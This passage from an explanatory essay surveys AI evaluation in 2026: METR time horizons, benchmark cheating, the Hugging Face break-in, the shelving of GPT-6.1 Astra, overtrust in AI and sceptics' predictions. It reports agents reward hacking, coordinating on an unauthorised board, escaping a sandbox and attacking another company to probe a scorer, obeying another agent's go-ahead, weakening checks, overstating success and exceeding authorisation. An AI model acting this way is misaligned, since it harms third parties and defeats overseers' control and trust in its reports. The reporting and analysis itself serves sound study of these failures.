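METR considers none of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. An optimist who quotes 270 hours as proof of a leap, or a sceptic who quotes 11.3 as proof of a slowdown, is using a figure that depends mostly on the scoring rule. METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve the post, though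 METR says this did not change its conclusions.

Other tests have the same weakness. Rogero describes how the software company Cursor audited 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a widely used programming test. An AI auditor judged that in 63 per cent of the successful runs, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

METR was nevertheless somewhat reassured by Sol's behaviour, because the cheating was obvious and OpenAI had reported incidents of its own, which suggests that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. This concern is reasonable, but it puts developers in an awkward position, because reducing the cheating that counts against them may not count in their favour. To address this, METR says outsiders need much deeper access to a company's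 internal systems than a test before release gives them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness didn't let anyone in. Unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the unauthorised message board they had set up.

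OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They could have submitted these flags and passed, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the specified weakness. They spent the next few days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to look for clues.

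Hundreds of agents broke into another company to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. Doing so did not raise their scores.

In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (Schneier, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier describes the agents as breaking in to steal the answers while trying to do what they had been asked. Wijk and colleagues think the agents cared more about understanding the scorer than stealing answers, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. The agents also recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI quotes one that hesitated for this reason, then carried on when another agent posted "GO", although that agent had no authority to approve the attack. A few refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical".

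Reward hacking doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments to help the others, even though this was likely to ruin their own chances of passing, which an agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a habit carried over from training in which agents were supposed to work together. If so, the agents had learned from training both to chase scores and to cooperate when they shouldn't.

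OpenAI says its own training probably contributed. During one training run that helped produce the main model, agents increasingly probed the systems around their tasks, and the training rewarded them for it. That model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the incident. The agents worked without many of the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. In later tests, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software made models over 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around them.

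Optimists can take some comfort from that figure, but it comes from OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues did not check it. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, and the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

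### GPT-6.1 Astra and the problem of the lazy agent

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model went beyond what users had authorised without asking them, and sometimes misreported what it had done. The model was also more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope.

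Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. This helps explain the failure, because users want an agent that gets past obstacles, and an agent may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that the right balance is hard to find.

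Britain's AI Security Institute tested the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated cybersecurity exercises before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks on outside software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it did so after being told that anything not on a list was off limits. The institute had switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it warned that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

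### How common is this in ordinary use?

When people ask a chatbot to summarise a report, it usually does so. The high rates of cheating come mainly from automatically scored tasks that are extremely hard or impossible, and some of the researchers chose such tasks to provoke cheating. METR acknowledges that a model might treat its tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. On the broad collection of tasks, METR detected no cheating in more than 99 per cent of runs even by o3, the worst offender it had seen by mid-2025.

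Developers have also reported progress. In May 2025 Anthropic said that its Claude 4 models were 65 per cent less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks prone to them. In August that year OpenAI said that deceptive responses, such as claiming to have finished work that wasn't done, had fallen from 4.8 per cent with o3 to 2.1 per cent with GPT-5 in conversations representative of real use. Companies have an obvious interest in such figures, but Zhong and colleagues also found that newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. (One of the three works at Anthropic.)

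GPT-5 had a 2.1 per cent rate of deception in OpenAI's figures, but it cheated on 76 per cent of the altered software tasks used by Zhong and colleagues. Both results can be right, because OpenAI tested mostly ordinary requests, while Zhong and colleagues tested tasks that a model can't complete honestly. Neither number is enough on its own, but a company that uses AI for harder work each year should probably pay more attention to the result from Zhong and colleagues.

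It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero, whose employer is firmly on the warners' side, calls the evidence mixed. Cursor found more cheating among more capable models, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern, except for Claude. On a third test, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. A reduction in cheating on one kind of task may also not carry over to another. METR reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a demanding programming test.

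Some of the best evidence about ordinary work comes from Transluce, a research organisation that searched records of real programming sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Rogero reports that both were common, but that the behaviour was flagrant or highly consequential in nearly 2 per cent of sessions. At that rate, a programmer with ten sessions a day would run into a severe case about once a week. That is tolerable if a person reviews the code, but much less so if another AI does.

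### What it would take to measure a genie

Most of these studies count cheating on programming tests, so they don't cover everyday tasks such as asking an agent to book a flight. Schneier and Raghavan's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) outlines how researchers might calculate a genie coefficient for such tasks, but the coefficient has no formula yet. Its name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that economists can calculate from a list of incomes.

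Schneier and Raghavan distinguish two ways an AI agent can go wrong. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted Midas his wish, does something the user never wanted, such as changing the user's phone number when asked to deal with spam calls. A "golem" genie does what the user wanted but harms other people, for example by flooding a ticket website with fake buyers to get the user into a concert. They exclude plain mistakes, like fetching the wrong quarter's sales figures, and cases in which an outsider tricks the agent.

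To compute the coefficient, researchers would need realistic tasks containing a shortcut that a reasonable person would reject, including some tasks that an agent couldn't complete honestly. They would run the agent in a sealed copy of a real system, with tools it could misuse. They would also need to repeat the tests with different surrounding software, because that software determines which tools an agent has and how much it can do without asking. People would then judge whether each result matched what a reasonable person would take the request to mean.

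Schneier and Raghavan want to weight each failure by the harm it would cause, which requires some difficult choices. Suppose one agent sends ten slightly rude emails and another empties a single bank account. By a simple count of failures, the first agent is ten times worse. If emptying an account counts as 50 times as harmful as sending a rude email, the second is five times worse. The agents' behaviour doesn't determine this weight, so two honest laboratories could choose different weights and rank the same agents in opposite orders.

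The measure also has to include whether the agent finished the job. Otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by refusing everything or asking endless questions, which would itself be specification gaming. OpenAI faced the same trade-off with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Reasonable people disagree about some requests too. Many customers would be happy for an agent to scare a shop into refunding a broken toaster by sending a stern legal letter, but fewer would approve of the fake letterhead in Schneier and Raghavan's example. Courts apply a reasonable-person standard despite such disagreements, but they do it slowly and one case at a time, and a benchmark would need thousands of judgements. Researchers would be tempted to use an AI judge, and an agent might then learn to do what that judge rates highly rather than what reasonable people would accept.

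The sealed copy may be the hardest part to get right. ExploitGym already had several features that Schneier and Raghavan recommend, including powerful tools, a strong temptation to cheat and tasks that no agent could complete honestly. OpenAI had tested the sandbox meant to contain its agents, but the agents still got out.

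## Do people credit AI with more understanding than it has?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face alarmed people because they were so capable. Critics who focus on AI's present harms, and sceptics who doubt that AI is as capable as it looks, worry more about people relying on AI for jobs it can't do. They think people make this mistake because fluent language makes a machine seem to understand far more than it does.

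### ELIZA and LaMDA

In 1966 Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who turns patients' remarks into questions. ELIZA searched each sentence for a keyword and applied a rule that rearranged the user's words. If someone typed that she was unhappy, a rule could pick out the word "unhappy" and put it into a question about how long she had been that way. If ELIZA found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

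Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on his chatbot, ELIZA, for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists suggested turning it into an automatic form of therapy. Junkee's *No, Google’s Chatbot Isn’t Sentient, We’re Just Idiots* quotes Weizenbaum's conclusion that very short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

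"Delusional" seems too strong a word for the secretary, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary. But ELIZA did show that feeling understood is poor evidence of understanding, because a program that understood nothing could produce that feeling.

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, or able to feel. Fortune (2022) reports that almost every prominent researcher who commented rejected his claim. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied in *Nonsense on Stilts* that LaMDA only matched patterns in human language and wasn't "remotely intelligent". Lemoine later acknowledged that he had no scientific basis for the claim and had made it on religious grounds. Three years later, Marcus wrote in *New adventures in AI hype* that his argument applied just as well to newer models.

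Marcus's reply combined a claim about sentience with one about understanding, and the two are better kept separate. A machine might have no feelings and still work out what a contract requires, so the evidence against sentience in LaMDA doesn't settle how much today's models understand or whether people can rely on them.

### Three ways to overrate a machine

In *Rebooting AI* (2019), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis identified three mistakes that lead people to overrate AI. One, which they called the gullibility gap, is the tendency to read a mind into a machine. Marcus later cited Lemoine as an example.

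The illusory progress gap is the mistake of taking success on an easy problem for success on a hard one. IBM's computer Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. *Rebooting AI* (Penguin Random House) argues that winning a game with fixed rules didn't mean that driverless cars or superintelligence were close. IBM went on to sell Watson to hospitals. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that one version learned partly from invented patients and made "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations for treating cancer. It also describes a project with the MD Anderson cancer centre, in which Watson struggled to extract the timing of treatments from doctors' disorganised notes. The centre cancelled the project after spending $62 million.

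The robustness gap is the mistake of assuming that a system that works sometimes will soon work reliably. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), a podcast interview, Marcus pointed out that engineers had been demonstrating self-driving cars for 30 or 40 years. Keeping a car in its lane is fairly easy, but judging when to change lanes is much harder, and unfamiliar situations cause the trouble.

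A good demonstration can mislead because small error rates compound over longer jobs. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't recover from a mistake will complete a five-step demonstration 95 per cent of the time, but a 100-step job only 37 per cent of the time. Raising its accuracy to 99.9 per cent per step would raise that last figure to 90 per cent. The gap between demonstrations and longer jobs can therefore stay wide for years and then close quite quickly, especially if the system learns to correct its own mistakes. Driverless taxis now operate in several American cities, later than their makers promised but sooner than many sceptics expected.

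### Guessing what else a model can do

People judge one another's abilities from small samples. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add, so nobody needs to test that. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people apply this habit to language models. They asked people how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and then asked them to reconsider. They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 kinds of test.

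Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so Vafa and colleagues concentrated on pairs that probably would. Wrong answers changed people's expectations more than right ones. Some of their inferences were badly wrong. For example, people who saw the model Llama-2 work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) reports that participants were much better at predicting how another person would do than how a model would.

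An example in the paper shows how a better model can lead to worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first, so it is at least as good as the first model on every question. Two users each have 100 questions of each kind. The first user notices the first model's limits, gives it only the arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. The second user sees the second model solve a multivariable problem, trusts it with everything and gets wrong answers to all 100 single-variable questions.

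To see whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues calculated a score from a person's confidence *b* that a model will answer a question correctly, and from *y*, which is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\ell_\alpha = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

The number *α* sets how much weight the score gives to questions the model gets wrong. A user who cares equally about the questions it gets right and those it gets wrong has an *α* of 1 and relies on the model when *b* is at least 50 per cent. A user with an *α* of 99 relies on it only when *b* is at least 99 per cent, which might be sensible for medical advice.

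GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models tested when *α* was 1 (0.569), but the worst when *α* was 99 (0.379). The small model Alpaca went from the worst score (0.466) to the best (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

The conclusion is plausible, but the numbers support it less strongly than they seem to. Vafa and colleagues divide each score by the highest the model could have achieved. When *α* is 99, the result is roughly how much people doubted the model, on average, on the questions it got wrong. People therefore doubted GPT-4 slightly less than Alpaca on the questions each got wrong. But the score leaves out how many mistakes each model makes, and GPT-4 makes far fewer. The differences are also tiny, and the confidence figures come from a statistical model of the survey answers, not from people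 deciding whether to use GPT-4.

A better model can do more harm if people check it less. Suppose a clerk checks all 100 answers from a model that gets ten wrong, and catches nine of the mistakes. A newer model gets only two wrong, so the clerk checks just one answer in ten. On average, 1.8 mistakes now get through instead of one. Saving 90 checks might be worth the extra mistakes for restaurant bookings, but not for doses of medicine.

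### Faster in memory, slower by the clock

People can misjudge AI even on work they have just done with it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the METR trial in which AI slowed developers down. Sixteen programmers did 246 real tasks on large public software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They listed their tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose the tasks on which the programmers could use AI.

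On average, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed it had reduced the time by 20 per cent, but the tasks had taken 19 per cent longer with AI. Economists and machine-learning researchers made even less accurate forecasts, expecting reductions of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

These programmers could estimate how long tasks would take reasonably well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times, but they were wrong about what AI would contribute. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing requests, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Some found the work less tiring with AI, which might explain why it felt faster, though Becker and colleagues could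 not establish this.

The trial was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent. The programmers also knew their projects extremely well, which left AI less to add. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models.

That warning was justified. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) studied 57 developers with newer tools. Tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the ten who had been in the earlier study, and 4 per cent less for the new recruits, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an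 hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

METR called these data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement, but in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) it was more confident that recent models were speeding developers up. The 19 per cent slowdown was measured with tools that most programmers have long since replaced, so it is not a reliable guide to AI in late 2026.

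The finding about self-deception has held up better. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the follow-up, used assumptions chosen to favour AI and estimated a speedup of about 20 per cent. Some of the difference could be real, because the survey and the follow-up involved different people and partly different tools. But the two figures would be hard to reconcile unless something changed dramatically in a few months, and people's own estimates have been wrong before.

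### When the product doesn't work

A programmer who overrates AI mostly loses time, but the consequences are worse when officials trust a system whose mistakes harm other people. Raji and colleagues describe Michigan's MIDAS software, which falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

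In Britain, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had taken English exams on behalf of visa applicants. It classified 58 per cent of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check this, but it began cancelling visas. Experts later disagreed about whether the error rate was 1 per cent or 30 per cent. If those rates apply to the roughly 34,000 invalid results, either about 340 or about 10,000 of them were wrong.

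Idaho built a formula to set how much help disabled people received, after discarding two-thirds of its records because of errors and nonsensical data. Staff who reviewed appeals could have corrected the results but felt that questioning them was "beyond my authority and my expertise". They deferred to the formula because it seemed official and technical, not because they imagined it had a mind. Overtrust can therefore do great damage without a chatbot or any illusion of understanding.

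Chatbots have added a more direct version of the problem. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that it was.

Raji and colleagues argue that critics often make the same mistake as customers and assume that a product works before debating whether it is fair, private or explainable. They cite a review of AI ethics guidelines in which only one of the guidelines suggested making sure AI meets the public's expectations. They use the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on the marketing it attacks. For example, campaigners warned that Cambridge Analytica could control voters by profiling their personalities, but its profiles were barely better than chance.

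A company can defend an intrusive hiring test by arguing that its benefits outweigh its harms. That defense fails if the test can't identify good employees, so a critic who shows this doesn't also need to prove that the test is unfair. Whether a test works is usually easier to measure than whether it is fair.

Raji and colleagues studied 283 cases from 2012 to 2021, which they selected because the technology had failed, so we can't infer from them how often AI fails. Some of the systems didn't use machine learning. We can learn a lot from these cases about how institutions treat a computer's output, but much less about the abilities of language models in 2026.

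Raji and colleagues also use this argument against people who warn about AI's dangers. They call fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature" because those fears assume the industry can get AI to carry out any clearly stated objective. That was a reasonable objection to some older stories about genies. But an AI system doesn't have to be reliable to be dangerous. The agents at Hugging Face, for example, broke into another company while failing at their assigned tasks.

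The two concerns can go together. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which Bengio chaired, adopts Raji and colleagues' classification of failures and warns that people may rely too heavily on general-purpose AI.

### Mitchell on jagged intelligence

Most of those cases involved narrow software, whereas a chatbot can discuss almost anything. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Melanie Mitchell distinguishes appearing to understand language from understanding it as people do. She accepts that AI has won gold medals in mathematics and helped solve research problems. But its abilities are jagged, meaning it can excel at one task and fail at another that looks similar or easier to a person.

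One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is still 190, but a model that treats the detail about size as an instruction to subtract gets 185. All the models tested did substantially worse on problems like this than on the originals.

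Mitchell thinks that tests of AI often exaggerate its ability. A model may have seen the questions during training, or may get the right answer for the wrong reason. One network trained to recognise cancerous skin lesions learned partly to look for rulers, because doctors more often photograph a malignant lesion with a ruler beside it. Tests written for people also aren't designed for a candidate that has memorised much of the internet.

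She attributes the jaggedness largely to how models learn. People explore the world with their bodies, want things and care about what happens to them, whereas a language model begins by predicting the next word. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting words well enough requires a model of the world and of people's hopes and motives. But he also says that AI systems generalise "dramatically worse than people", so the two disagree more about the causes of the failures than about the failures themselves.

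Mitchell seems right to infer that AI doesn't represent the world as people do. That doesn't show that AI understands nothing, because people also make strange errors when a problem is badly suited to how their minds work. If a newer model solves the kiwi problem, Mitchell's criticism of tests also allows her to say that the model may have seen the published version. She would often be right, but a sceptic who can explain away every success needs to say in advance what would count as understanding.

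Safety warners can accept most of her evidence. *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also says that today's AI is shallow in some ways and that human strengths are a poor guide to what it will find easy. But these warners don't expect the shallowness to last.

### The sceptics' record

Sceptics have made many specific claims about what AI couldn't do, and quite a few no longer hold. PrometheusRoot's *Rebooting AI*, a largely sympathetic book review, notes that language models can now do several things the book treated as far out of reach. Scry AI's *Limitations of Contemporary AI Systems and Their Consequences* describes how Marcus asked Google's image generator Imagen for a horse riding an astronaut and didn't get one in four attempts. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* lists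 other supposed limits, including ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people can solve.

| Claim | Made by | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't find a department store that isn't Macy's, because it doesn't grasp "not" | Marcus and Davis, 2019 | done |
| nobody can tell a language model to include one thing and ignore another | Marcus, 2021 | done in ordinary use, though not every time |
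| no language model will learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | LeCun, 2022 | done |
| AI can't draw a horse riding an astronaut | Marcus, 2022 | done |
| language models can't solve the ARC-AGI puzzles | various researchers | done for the original set |
| no robot can do general housework | Marcus and Davis, 2019 | still true |
| language models can't be trusted not to make things up | Marcus, repeatedly | still true, but it happens less often |
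| a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence | LeCun and Jacob Browning, 2022 | unsettled |

In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 97.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on the original ARC-AGI puzzles. LeCun and Browning's claim is hard to test because developers no longer train the leading systems on language alone. They also use images and the results of the systems' own attempts at problems.

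Some cases are harder to judge. According to Big Think, Marcus found that language models often produced nonsense when he slightly changed the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a sheep and some vegetables across a river. OpenAI's o1 model improved on this kind of reasoning, but Marcus still considered it flawed. In 2021 he also predicted that the problem of toxic language would "never" be solved with this kind of model. Chatbots are now polite in most conversations, but users can still trick them into breaking their rules, so his prediction holds only if solving the problem means eliminating it completely.

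The failed predictions mostly named a task and treated failure at it as evidence of a permanent limit. The predictions that survive are mostly about reliability, but they are harder to disprove because sceptics rarely say how reliable AI would have to be. Marcus wrote in 2012 that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon", which no particular achievement could disprove. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a forum post, does name the problems, including reliability and continual learning (continuing to learn from experience after training). But it also claims that language models have made no progress on any of them, which is very hard to defend for reliability.

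The argument about reliability still holds in a narrower form. One success is weak evidence that a model will succeed next time, and people still overestimate how much models have helped them. "Don't trust it" was good general advice in 2019, but it is less useful now that a model may be right 98 times in 100. Users need to know how often the model fails at their particular task and whether anyone would notice.

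The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, argues that improving AI's best performance proves little if its worst performance doesn't improve. It based this partly on very low scores on the second version of ARC-AGI, but later models have scored far higher, so that supposed weak point has improved too. As the obvious failures disappear, though, the remaining ones are increasingly in places where a person wouldn't think to look.

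## Do people underestimate what AI can already do?

Many safety warners, and many people who build AI, think the public underestimates it, rather than overestimating it as Marcus and Mitchell fear. In their view, most people have tried only old or free products, so they don't realise what the best systems can do and aren't preparing for them.

### Karpathy's two groups

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, wrote on social media about a growing gap in how people understood AI's abilities. He thought two groups were talking past each other because they were using different AI tools. One group had tried the free version of ChatGPT sometime in the previous year and now laughed at videos of its mistakes, such as ChatGPT's voice mode fumbling the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash. The other group paid for the newest agents and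 used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. They had watched an agent solve programming problems that they would expect to take a person days or weeks, and they took AI's risks far more seriously.

Price explains only part of this. Karpathy thought that even someone paying $200 a month could miss most of the recent progress if they used AI for searching, writing and advice, where it had improved less. He gave two reasons for the difference. First, developers now improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. This method suits programming very well. If a model writes 16 versions of a function and three pass the tests, a computer can reward those three without asking anyone's opinion, then do the same for thousands of other functions. There is no such test for writing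 like a wedding speech. Second, businesses pay well for AI that writes code, so the companies put most of their effort there.

His example was OpenAI, whose voice mode got very easy questions wrong while its best coding agent, Codex, could spend an hour reorganising an entire body of code, or find and exploit security weaknesses. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) added that the voice mode gave April 2024 as the date its knowledge ended, so it was probably running on a model about two years old. Many people would assume the AI they can talk to is the smartest one.

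METR's newest tests support Karpathy's explanation of why code and mathematics are ahead. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) includes results on tasks requiring judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There is much less evidence for Karpathy's claim about what the public believes, which he based on his own social media feed.

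### Shumer's flip phone

Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, had made a similar case in February in an essay that reportedly drew more than 80 million views, according to Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening*. In the version Fortune published, *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) wrote that the free tools were over a year behind the paid ones, and that judging AI by them was like judging smartphones by a flip phone. He described asking an AI for an app, leaving his computer for four hours and coming back to a finished product that was "usually perfect". He also wrote that a lawyer friend kept finding reasons why AI wouldn't work at his firm, while the managing partner of a large firm was using it for hours every day.

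Shumer was right that many people use weaker models, but "over a year" was too long for ordinary typed chats. OpenAI gave free users limited access to GPT-5 when it released the model in August 2025, six months before his essay. For the voice mode, he could have said nearly two years.

In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Marcus objected that Shumer had no data showing that AI could write complex apps without errors. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had found Anthropic's coding agent sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once deleted her correct recordings of English sounds and replaced them with AI-generated ones that were all slightly wrong. Marcus conceded that something had changed recently. A programmer friend told him that a user could now describe a program, leave the AI to work on it and sometimes get the right answer. The friend thought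 this made the tools more dangerous, because people would stop checking.

Some optimists also think people underrate AI, but disliked the essay for a different reason. In *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply to Shumer, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed with him about what AI can do but objected to his comparing its arrival to Covid. They think the fear this comparison encourages pushes legislators to restrict a tool that lets anyone with a phone build software.

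### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizons are the most widely quoted evidence that AI is further along than people think. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its staff hire skilled professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and average the times of those who succeed. They then run each model on each task six times and fit a curve that predicts how often the model will succeed on a task of a given length. If *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

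$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The number *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
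| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from a table METR (2026) published in January, before it corrected an error that had raised recent values by up to a fifth. From GPT-4 to Mythos, the horizon grew at least 270-fold in three years, doubling about every four and a half months. The original paper had found a doubling every seven months since 2019.

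A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 16 hours, or do whatever a professional does in two days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people it times are more like new hires, who don't know the project, and that its tasks are tidier than most real work. Success also varies among test tasks of similar length. On those that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and got mixed results on the rest.

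The measure is least certain for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and cheating has made later models even harder to score.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a person two minutes are barely easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. A model can therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models passed through that lower range mostly in 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration since then is probably an illusion. The growth from one hour to 12 is harder to dismiss.

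*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by a pseudonymous analyst (ErnestScribbler, 2026), instead examined the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. Plausible errors in those estimates could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but would change the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. The uncertainty about any one model's horizon is therefore large, though small compared with a 270-fold rise.

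### Half the time is not most of the time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus complained that people alarmed by the Mythos result had overlooked that it was for a 50 per cent success rate. A tool that fails half the time may be very useful to a programmer who checks everything, but useless to a bank that sends the output straight to customers.

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours for 50 per cent success and 63 minutes for 80 per cent. Those figures make *b* about 0.53, so the formula predicts success on 66 per cent of four-hour tasks and 90 per cent of 15-minute ones. Extending the curve to 99 per cent gives a horizon of about nine seconds. That figure isn't literal, because METR has too few very short tasks to test it, but it shows how little one can learn about reliability from a 50 per cent figure.

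Marcus's point affects the level of the time horizon much more than its trend. METR's 80 per cent horizon was 37 seconds for GPT-4 and about a hundred times longer for Opus 4.6. He also mocks forecasters who extend the curve indefinitely, comparing them to someone who expects a baby that doubles its weight in four months to weigh a trillion pounds by college. The curve will certainly bend at some point, but the comparison doesn't show when.

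### From 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of them. When the test was released in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of 0.5 per cent among the leading AI models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. Anyone still relying on the March result by then would have badly underestimated what AI could do in these games.

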